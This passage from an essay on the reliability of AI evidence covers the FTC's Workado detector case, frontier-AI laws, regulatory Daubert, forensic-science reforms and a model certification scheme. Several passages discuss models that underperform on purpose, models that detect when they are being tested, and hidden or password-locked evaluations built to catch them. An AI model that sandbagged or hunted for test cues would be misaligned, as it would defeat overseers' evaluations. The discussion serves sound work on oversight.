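In the FTC's announcement of the case, an FTC official said the product "did no better than a coin toss", which may be unfair to the detector. The FTC's analysis describes the 53% as a result on AI-generated text, so it would be the share of AI text that the detector caught. A coin toss would flag 50% of AI text, but also 50% of human text. If the detector wrongly flagged only 1% of human text, its likelihood ratio would be 53, and a flag would be strong evidence that a text was AI-generated. If it wrongly flagged 50%, the ratio would be about 1.06, and a flag would be almost worthless. The 98% claim was still indefensible, because a detector that misses nearly half of AI text can't be 98% accurate on a collection that contains much of it.

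Workado settled, so no judge tested the FTC's evidence. The commissioners approved the final order by three votes to none, and MLex's *US FTC gives final approval to consent order with Workado* (2025) dates the approval to 28 August. These are its main terms:

- Workado may not make claims about how well its AI detectors work unless the claims are not misleading and it has "competent and reliable evidence" for them at the time.
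- The evidence must be sufficient in quantity, quality and timeliness.
- The company must keep that evidence and describe it on any web page where it makes a claim.
- It must email eligible customers about the settlement, and file compliance reports after one year and in each of the three years after that.

The terms the FTC lists do not include a payment, but each later violation could cost up to $53,088. The order lasts 20 years, with some exceptions, and also covers image and video detectors.

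Rule 702 and the FTC both put the burden on whoever makes the claim. The FTC did not have to prove how accurate the detector was, because it is enough that an advertiser lacked support for a claim when making it. The timeliness requirement is particularly useful for detectors, whose miss rates can jump when a new model comes out. But the order sets no minimum accuracy, so Workado could keep selling a detector that was right 53% of the time if it said so. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) says the standard of proof for claims about AI performance is still developing and is likely to involve information on how a company trained and tested its model.

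### What the new AI laws ask for

Three laws on the most advanced models require developers to produce or publish safety evidence, but none sets an error rate for the tests.

| Law | Evidence required | In force in December 2026? | Standard of reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Evaluations of models with "systemic risk", including documented adversarial testing | Yes, since August 2025 | Protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art |
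| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework, and summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments for new models | Yes, since January 2026 | The developer's own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | Disclosures, a published safety framework and incident reports | No, it starts on 1 January 2027 | Much as in California, but a state regulator can add rules |

The European law is the most demanding. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine the developers of such models, although developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

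A voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can satisfy the Act. Its safety chapter comes closer than any of the statutes to the questions that PCAST asked of forensic methods. Signatories must run evaluations that have internal validity (the result is not an artefact of the test), external validity (it carries over to behaviour outside the test) and reproducibility. They must also work as hard as a realistic attacker would to draw out a model's abilities, and guard against models that underperform on purpose. Like the code on marking AI content, this one sets no maximum error rate, and it doesn't specify how many runs are enough.

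SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, places its heaviest duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they judge whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, which the law defines as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. For each new frontier model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part.

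SB 53 requires developers to follow the framework they published and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. It doesn't set a standard for the quality of the assessments. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A developer that makes vague promises therefore faces less legal risk than one that commits to 3,000 runs and stops at 2,000. Regulators could fix this by specifying what a framework must contain, such as the number of scenarios, a test of the grader and a threshold set in advance.

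New York is set up to do this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 with a memo criticizing broad duties "without adequate specificity", and signed a rewritten version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the result closely tracks SB 53, with a few important differences. One is that the New York Department of Financial Services will have broad powers to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that a new office within the department will write the rules. That office will need people who understand model evaluations, a skill bank supervisors usually lack.

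Large developers again have the heaviest duties. They must, in Davis Polk's summary, "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

The federal government may block both state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so blocking one would take a successful court challenge or action by Congress.

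### Should agencies have to pass Daubert?

Some lawyers have long wanted the courtroom test to cover agencies too. Raul and Dwyer (2003), in *Regulatory Daubert*, argue that if private litigants are entitled to sound science, the public should get it when an agency makes national policy. They quote an expert panel convened by the EPA, which reported in 1992 that many people thought the agency's science was "adjusted to fit policy". Under their proposal, judges would examine an agency's methods without replacing its policy choices, and agencies would have to disclose their assumptions and uncertainties. They think this fits the existing review for arbitrary action, but they want judges to defer much less.

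At the time, two courts had rejected the idea of applying Daubert to regulators' evidence, and none had directly accepted it. The Oklahoma Bar Association later described a state case in which the court applied something like Daubert to a horse racing commission's expert evidence, without deciding whether it had to.

The main reply is that Congress let agencies act before there was proof of harm. Wagner explains that Congress passed the environmental laws of the 1970s because lawsuits had failed to control toxic chemicals. A plaintiff had to prove that a substance had caused harm, and most manufacturers escaped liability because nobody knew the long-term effects. Most of the new statutes told the EPA to err on the side of protection. Judges who demanded courtroom proof would restore the problem that the laws were meant to solve. In an earlier article, Wagner (2003) warned that this and similar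 reforms could do significant damage to "already crippled administrative processes".

Bernstein, a law professor who thinks Daubert improved evidence in court, also opposes applying it to agencies. His abstract, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *What to Do About Federal Agency Science*, gives three reasons. Courts are no better at science than agencies are. Much of the criticism is about the legal standard an agency has to apply, which Daubert doesn't address. Rule 702 excludes speculation about past events, while agencies often have to speculate about future risk. He makes an exception for hearings where each side hires experts to argue over what caused one person's injury, as in Vaccine Act claims.

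A hearing on whether an AI wrote a particular student's essay looks a lot like Bernstein's exception. A decision on whether to let a company release a new model is different because it concerns what might happen, and the best available evidence may be a trial with 16 participants.

A regulator can screen evidence for reliability without waiting for proof of harm. An expert who reports a 20% chance that a hazard is real, and can show where the figure comes from, has a reliable opinion even though the hazard is probably not real. Schachtman Law's *Professor Bernstein's Critique of Regulatory Daubert* makes the related point that Rule 702's demands on knowledge are not especially strict, and that some statutes let agencies decide on less. But Daubert works by exclusion, which can lose useful information. Suppose a regulator starts with a 5% estimate that a model can do something dangerous, and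 two independent but crude tests each multiply the odds by 1.5. The odds rise from 1:19 to 2.25:19, a probability of about 11%. A gatekeeper who excluded each test as too weak would leave the estimate at 5%. If the tests share a flaw, the second adds less than it appears to.

The *International AI Safety Report*, written by about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and first published in January 2025, calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". AI abilities can arrive suddenly, so waiting for strong evidence could leave society unprepared, but rules based on thin evidence may turn out to be useless or unnecessary.

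Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a high bar for evidence leads governments to neglect some risks systematically, partly because the industry shapes which evidence exists. They note that tobacco companies used calls for more research to delay regulation. They propose starting with rules that produce evidence, such as duties to document and report. This seems right for AI, because developers hold most of the data. Their argument supports heavy restrictions less well, because evidence would also be lacking if the risk were small.

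### How probable must the harm be?

The dispute becomes clearer if the probability of harm is kept apart from the probability that justifies doing something about it. Let *p* be the probability that the harm is real, C₁ the cost of acting when it is not, and C₂ the cost of failing to act when it is. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C₁, and doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × C₂. Acting is better when *p* × C₂ is larger than (1 − *p*) × C₁, which rearranges to

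*p* > C₁ / (C₁ + C₂)

If failing to act is nine times as bad as acting wrongly, the threshold probability for acting is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 50%, the "more likely than not" standard of an ordinary civil case. Someone who would rather free ten guilty people than convict one innocent person needs a probability of about 91% to convict.

The cost ratios below are only illustrations, but they show why one body of evidence can justify one measure and not another.

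| Measure | What a mistake would cost the developer and its users | C₂ compared with C₁ | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report test results | Staff time and some loss of secrecy | 99 times | 1% |
| Three-month delay to a release | Lost sales, and lost benefits to users | 9 times | 10% |
| Fine | Punishment for something the developer didn't do | Equal | 50% |

In the earlier example, a clean result from a test that catches 70% of capable models cut the chance of a dangerous ability from 50% to 23%, which still justifies the delay. A clean result from a test that catches 95% would cut it to about 5%, so the regulator should allow the release but keep the reporting duty. Starting from 50%, a test has to catch about 89% of capable models before a clean result justifies lifting the delay, and about 99% before it justifies lifting the reporting duty. Nobody has measured any test for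 a grave danger well enough to show that it meets either threshold, so developers who want to release sooner have a reason to pay for measuring their tests' miss rates.

C₂ is the harm the measure would actually prevent, minus the loss the measure itself would cause. If a delay causes a loss of 1 unit and prevents 10 units of harm, C₂ is 9. If safeguards built during the delay would stop only half the harm, C₂ falls to 4 and the threshold rises to 20%. C₁ can include more than money. Truong (2000) observes in *Daubert and Judicial Review* that closing a nuclear plant to avoid radiation could worsen acid rain, because people would burn more fossil fuel. Delaying a model that helps doctors could also lead to deaths.

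A regulator that follows the rule will often look mistaken. Nine in ten of the releases it delays at exactly 10% risk would have been harmless, and the companies will point this out. The delays could still be worth it if the cost estimates were right, but those estimates are guesses for any catastrophe that has never happened. People who put C₂ at 4 times C₁ and people who put it at 99 times will disagree about almost every release, even if they accept the same test results.

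The formula at least makes that disagreement explicit. Raul and Dwyer cite Wagner's 1995 argument that agencies practise a "science charade", presenting policy choices as technical findings to avoid answering for them. Evaluators can estimate *p* and state their uncertainty, but officials accountable to voters should decide how much a delay matters compared with a disaster, and publish that judgement before the results come in.

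To justify a fine, a regulator has to show that the company probably broke a rule, which is often easier than showing that its model is dangerous. The FTC could pursue Workado by showing that the company had no good evidence for its advertising. Seeking a fine can also mean that the courtroom rules apply again. California's attorney general has to sue to collect a penalty under SB 53, and in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) the Supreme Court held that people accused of fraud by the Securities and Exchange Commission have a right to a jury if the agency seeks a civil penalty. A regulator that might later fine a developer should therefore keep transcripts, test versions and grading records to the standard a trial judge would expect, even if it first uses them only to ask for a delay.

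## Which reforms of forensic science would carry over to AI evidence?

Since the failures of hair, bite-mark and bullet-lead analysis, some forensic laboratories have started secretly testing their own staff, standards bodies have published hundreds of documents, and a regulator in England and Wales has gained legal powers over the field. Much of this would help with AI evidence. But the reforms mostly depend on a method staying about as accurate as it was when tested, and a new AI model can suddenly make a detector much less accurate.

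### Hidden tests in Houston

Accredited laboratories have to take proficiency tests, but analysts usually know they are being tested because the samples arrive in unfamiliar packaging. In a 1977 national study, American laboratories received both announced tests and tests disguised as ordinary work, and they made errors more often on the disguised ones.

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which does most of its work for the city's police, began hiding tests among its real cases in 2015. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) explain how in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*. Quality staff, who work separately from the analysts, invent a suspect, an address and an offence. They prepare evidence with a known answer, such as blood with a measured amount of alcohol, and take it to the police property room. Several police officers let the staff send in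 requests under their names.

By the end of 2018, the quality staff had submitted 973 test cases. Analysts had finished 901 of them, all satisfactorily, and had spotted 51 as tests. Some had noticed that the handwriting on a form was too neat for a police officer's, or that fingerprints on a crowbar were in places where nobody would grip it. To make the forms look less neat, the quality staff began writing with the wrong hand. Analysts who spot a test get a gift card, and those who wrongly report a real case as a test pay a dollar.

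The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because an inconclusive answer could count as "satisfactory". *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) covers 51 cases up to June 2021. Examiners made no false matches or false eliminations, but of 143 comparisons between items fired from different guns, they called 106 inconclusive and correctly eliminated only 37. By the 3/*n* rule, no false matches in 37 conclusions is compatible with an error rate of about 8%.

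The programme has also led the laboratory to fix problems that an announced test might have missed. After one analyst captured only part of some text messages from a phone, the laboratory rewrote its instructions. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, a Houston Law Review article, argues that the hidden cases will eventually supply an error rate for each discipline as the laboratory practises it. The supplies are mostly cheap, apart from blood samples, but Hundl and colleagues estimate that a laboratory needs at least two full-time staff to run such a programme.

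An AI detector does not need hidden tests in the same way, because a fixed classifier gives a text the same score whether or not it comes from a tester. Testers should still use ordinary customer accounts, in case a vendor treats theirs differently. Hidden tests are needed for the people who use the detector. A university could add essays that students wrote under supervision to its queue without telling staff, then check whether they remove the assignment question before running the detector and what they do after a false flag. For provenance records, a tester could submit a validly signed file with misleading content, as Horshack did with the Nikon camera.

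Hidden tests would help most with safety evaluations, since models often suspect that they are being tested. A developer could mix test tasks into a model's ordinary work at a low rate. Houston's crime laboratory aims for tests to make up about 5% of its caseload. Testers could search the model's written reasoning for whatever revealed a test, then remove that cue. They should not copy Houston's practice of giving analysts a gift card for spotting a test, because rewarding a model in this way would train it to look for tests. Even in Houston, the reward made analysts hyperaware of the programme. Hidden tests also can't be used for the gravest dangers. Houston can safely invent a drink-driving case, but no developer should hide a real opportunity to make a pathogen in a model's ordinary work.

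### Published standards and official tests

The US standards agency NIST runs the Organization of Scientific Area Committees (OSAC), which keeps a registry of approved forensic standards. The registry grew from 211 standards in November 2024 (NIST, *OSAC Registry Standards List*, 2024) to 262 in September 2026 (NIST, *OSAC Standards Bulletin*, 2026). More than 290 forensic providers take part in implementing the standards. Adoption is voluntary, and NIST's form for tracking it lets a laboratory answer "will not implement".

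These numbers measure activity, not accuracy. Five of the 14 standards that joined the registry on 1 September concern training, and an examiner can complete the training for a method that nobody has validated. Standards are still useful where practice varies for no good reason. A standard for text detectors could set the threshold, the minimum text length and how the file is prepared. Provenance records already have a common technical standard, C2PA, and the closest equivalent for safety evaluations is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

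Listings on the OSAC registry also come up for renewal. In January 2026, NIST extended two training standards for another three years. That interval may suit a standard for training in paint analysis, but it is far too long to rely on a detector's error rate without measuring it again.

NIST's tests of AI detectors are a closer counterpart to the studies that PCAST wanted. *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which some teams entered generators, which wrote summaries of sets of articles, and others entered detectors, which tried to tell those summaries from human ones. Some generators fooled most of the detectors, while some detectors caught the output of almost every generator. In the worst pairings, a detector scored AI summaries as almost certainly human.

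The detectors improved over three rounds, but part of the gain may have come from teams dropping out, since 11 outside teams entered the first round and only six entered the third. The pilot covered only text written entirely by AI. Similarly, the *2025 NIST GenAI (Pilot) Evaluation Plan for Image Generators* (Awad, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) left out pictures that AI had merely sharpened or resized. The tests therefore don't address disputes in which AI polished a student's draft or enhanced a bystander's video, as in *Puloka*.

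NIST scheduled a second text test and an image-watermark test for October 2026, with image and audio tests to follow. Repeated testing against new generators is the right design for this kind of evidence. A court would also need results for the exact commercial version of the detector used on the exhibit.

### A regulator with a statutory code

In England and Wales, an act of 2021 gave the Forensic Science Regulator power to set a binding code, investigate laboratories and seek injunctions. The first code took effect in October 2023 and the second in October 2025. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2025) sets out how a laboratory must show that a method works:

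- It must fix the pass criteria before it starts the validation experiments.
- If the method fails, the laboratory must abandon it, or amend it and re-examine and repeat the study. It should consider whether reusing the same samples would tune the method to the test.
- It must write a plain-language statement of the method's strengths and limits, which should take up no more than two sides of paper.
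- It must validate the method again after any change that could affect the results, and even a software update may need checking.
- It must tell the Regulator promptly about serious errors and assess their effect on cases it has already reported.

Under the code, commercial confidentiality also does not override the duty to disclose validation records, and refusing to disclose them may prevent a laboratory from using a method. This rule would have settled much of the argument in *Pickett* before trial.

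Almost all of these rules would suit AI detectors and the software that verifies provenance records. Fixed criteria would also address Mowshowitz's complaint about Anthropic's biology trial. But the code covers only criminal justice, so it doesn't apply to a university's detector. It applies to specialist video work but not yet to speech and audio analysis, so it probably doesn't cover tests for cloned voices. The UK government (2025) explained that the second version dropped the compliance requirement for some activities because nobody had yet developed a suitable way to regulate them.

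The code is also too recent to have much of a record. A regulator's benefit is hard to measure because it lies mostly in preventing errors, whereas Houston can at least count its hidden cases.

### Limits on wording, and likelihood ratios

Rule 702 and rulings such as *Abruquah* now limit what examiners may claim, but examiners can still express the same confidence in new words. Houston's firearms examiners identify a gun to the "practical, not absolute" exclusion of all others. Their laboratory says this means the chance that another gun made the marks is "so remote as to be considered a practical impossibility". Zero errors in 37 conclusions is too little evidence to support that claim.

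A better limit would tie the wording to a measured rate. The English code goes part of the way by generally requiring experts who evaluate findings to consider them under two competing explanations, normally one from each side. This comparison has the structure of a likelihood ratio even when the expert doesn't calculate a number.

The choice of which two claims to compare matters a great deal for AI evidence. Pangram's results showed that a flag can be strong evidence that AI touched a text but weak evidence that AI drafted it rather than just polished it. With a camera's valid signature, the two claims might be that the camera photographed a real accident and that it photographed a staged one. The camera would sign both pictures, so the ratio is 1 and the signature doesn't help distinguish the two claims.

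For a safety evaluation, the two competing hypotheses would be that the model has a dangerous ability and that it doesn't. If models without the ability never pass the test, the likelihood ratio of a failed attempt is the test's miss rate. Nobody has measured that rate for the most serious dangers, so an expert should report how many runs and scenarios the testers tried and what they saw, without giving a ratio.

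### Reopening old cases

In 2013 Texas became the first state to pass a law letting convicted people seek a new trial on the ground that the forensic science used against them was flawed. They must also show that they probably would not have been convicted without that evidence, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *New Report Reveals Texas Junk Science Statute Fails to Adequately Provide Relief*.

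Texas Defender Service's *An Unfulfilled Promise*, a study by an advocacy group, examined the 74 applications that courts decided between September 2013 and December 2023. Its percentages imply that about 15 succeeded. Courts dismissed 28 on procedural grounds. One of the 19 people who applied without a lawyer won, and none of the 25 applications from people under a death sentence succeeded. Claims involving DNA made up 43% of the total but 73% of the successes. The law seems to work better when newer, stronger science can supply the answer than when the old science has only lost its support.

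Robert Roberson's case is an example of the second kind. Texas was due to execute him on 16 October 2025 in a case that relied on a diagnosis of shaken baby syndrome. A week before that date, the state's highest criminal court halted the execution by five votes to four (Texas Tribune, 2025). It sent the case back to a trial court, and TCADP's *Seeking Justice for Robert Roberson* reports that his lawyers were still filing arguments there in June 2026.

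Correcting past decisions requires a record of which cases relied on the method, a way to tell the people affected, and a way for them to challenge the decision. AI software should make the first step easier than it was with hair comparison. A university that kept its students' essays could rescore thousands of them in a day, provided that the vendor kept the old version running. Provenance records allow an even quicker correction, as Nikon's withdrawal of its certificates shows. A developer that finds a fault in a safety evaluation can withdraw a model it hosts, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded.

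The English code requires laboratories to report problems with their work to whoever commissioned it, often the police, and the FBI wrote to agencies about bullet lead analysis. For AI detectors, the duty to notify should extend to the person flagged, who has the strongest reason to act on the information.

### Error rates that expire

A person's fingerprints stay the same for life, so a good study of fingerprint examiners remains useful for years. It does age a little, because a larger database contains more close look-alikes. A detector's miss rate can become outdated in a day. Suppose a detector catches 90% of essays from the generators in its test but only 20% from a new one, which is about how Pangram did on Muse-Glimmer. If the new model writes a share *s* of all AI essays, the detector's overall catch rate is

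90% − (70% × *s*)

It falls to 83% when the new model writes a tenth of the essays and to 55% when that model writes half, although the detector is the same.

Unlike fingerprints, fakes also change as their makers adapt to detectors. Suppose a detector misses 10% of a generator's images, independently each time, and a forger can use the same detector. The forger has a 65% chance of getting at least one image past it in ten attempts, and a 90% chance in 22. A clean result on an image the forger chose is therefore almost no evidence that the image is real. NIST's contests allow for this by letting generators compete against detectors. Testers can also keep some test material private, as they do for safety evaluations.

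The FBI tested 169 fingerprint examiners to learn about examiners in general, but a safety evaluation of a new frontier model tests only that model. Even if testers run it thousands of times, they learn only how it behaves in the scenarios they tested.

They could, however, sample the work of evaluators. An independent body could plant hidden abilities in some models, leave others alone, and send both to evaluation teams without telling them which was which. This would be a blind proficiency test using the password-locked models described earlier. Under the illustrative costs in the last section, a test had to catch about 89% of capable models before a clean result justified lifting a three-month delay. To show that rate with 95% confidence, a team would have to find the hidden ability in 26 out of 26 independent planted models. To show the 99% rate needed to lift the reporting duty with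 the same confidence, it would have to find 299 out of 299. Planted abilities may still be easier to find than natural ones, so passing would be necessary but not enough on its own.

### A certificate for one detector, from start to finish

Take a hypothetical text detector, version 4.1, that several universities want to use. An independent body could certify it as follows.

The certificate covers university students' English essays of 300 to 1,000 words, with the question and formatting removed. It compares the explanation that one of six named generators wrote the essay with the explanation that the student wrote it without AI. It excludes essays that AI polished, translated or disguised.

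**Pass marks.** Before testing, the body caps the false positive rate at 0.5%, at 95% confidence, and requires a catch rate of at least 80% for each generator separately. It does not add up points, because that method let one watermark in Tamim and Khan's study pass while missing most marked texts.

**Testing.** The body collects one supervised essay from each of 2,000 students, including students with disabilities and students working in a second language. The detector may wrongly flag at most four, because five would put the upper confidence limit on its false-positive rate above 0.5%. The body also has each generator write 200 essays. The detector must catch at least 170 from each generator to show that its true detection rate is at least 80%.

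Suppose the detector wrongly flags three human essays, which puts the upper limit on its false positive rate at about 0.39%. It catches more than 180 essays from each of five generators but only 150 from the sixth, so the certificate lists only the first five. For those five, dividing a detection rate of 80% by 0.39% gives a flag a likelihood ratio of about 200.

**Wording.** Every flag comes with the same statement:

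> Version 4.1 of the detector flagged this essay. Tests completed in January 2027 support a false positive rate of no more than 1 in 250 for comparable essays that students wrote without AI. The detector may also flag an essay that a student wrote and AI then reworded. This result does not give the probability that the student used AI.

The detector gives no "human" verdict, because an unflagged essay may come from a generator outside the list.

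**Retesting.** The trigger determines how much the body has to repeat.

| What happens | What expires | What the body tests |
|---|---|---|
| A company releases a major generator | Any general claim about the catch rate | 200 essays from the new generator |
| Universities want to use the detector on another kind of writing | Nothing within the old scope | Human and AI samples of the new kind |
| The vendor changes the detector | The whole certificate | Everything, with new human essays |

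In March a company releases a new generator, and the detector catches 40 of its 200 essays. The body publishes this result and leaves the generator off the list. Flags from version 4.1 keep their value as evidence, because the new model has not changed how that version scores human essays. In May the vendor trains version 4.2 to catch the new model. Version 4.2 needs a full test, because Nakajima and Mizuno found that an updated detector can become worse at catching text from older models.

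**Errors.** Each university logs every score with the detector version, the threshold and a hash of the essay, and keeps the essay itself until the time for appeals has passed. In June a researcher finds that version 4.1 flags 5% of human-written essays that end with a long reference list. If the universities had scanned 3,000 such essays, the detector would have flagged about 150 honest students, compared with the 12 or fewer expected from the certificate.

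The vendor has to tell the certifying body at once, without waiting for a full review, and the body suspends the certificate for essays with reference lists. The universities then find the affected cases in their logs, rescore them without the lists, and write to every flagged student, including those they have already punished. They reopen any finding that depended on the score.

Certification would cost money, and vendors who paid for it directly would have some influence over the tester. A fee on all vendors, paid into a common fund, would weaken that influence. The certificate could also do harm if a disciplinary panel took "certified" to mean "proven". Its scope is also narrow, because many students use AI to reword their own drafts, and even a flag from a certified detector would be of little help in those cases.
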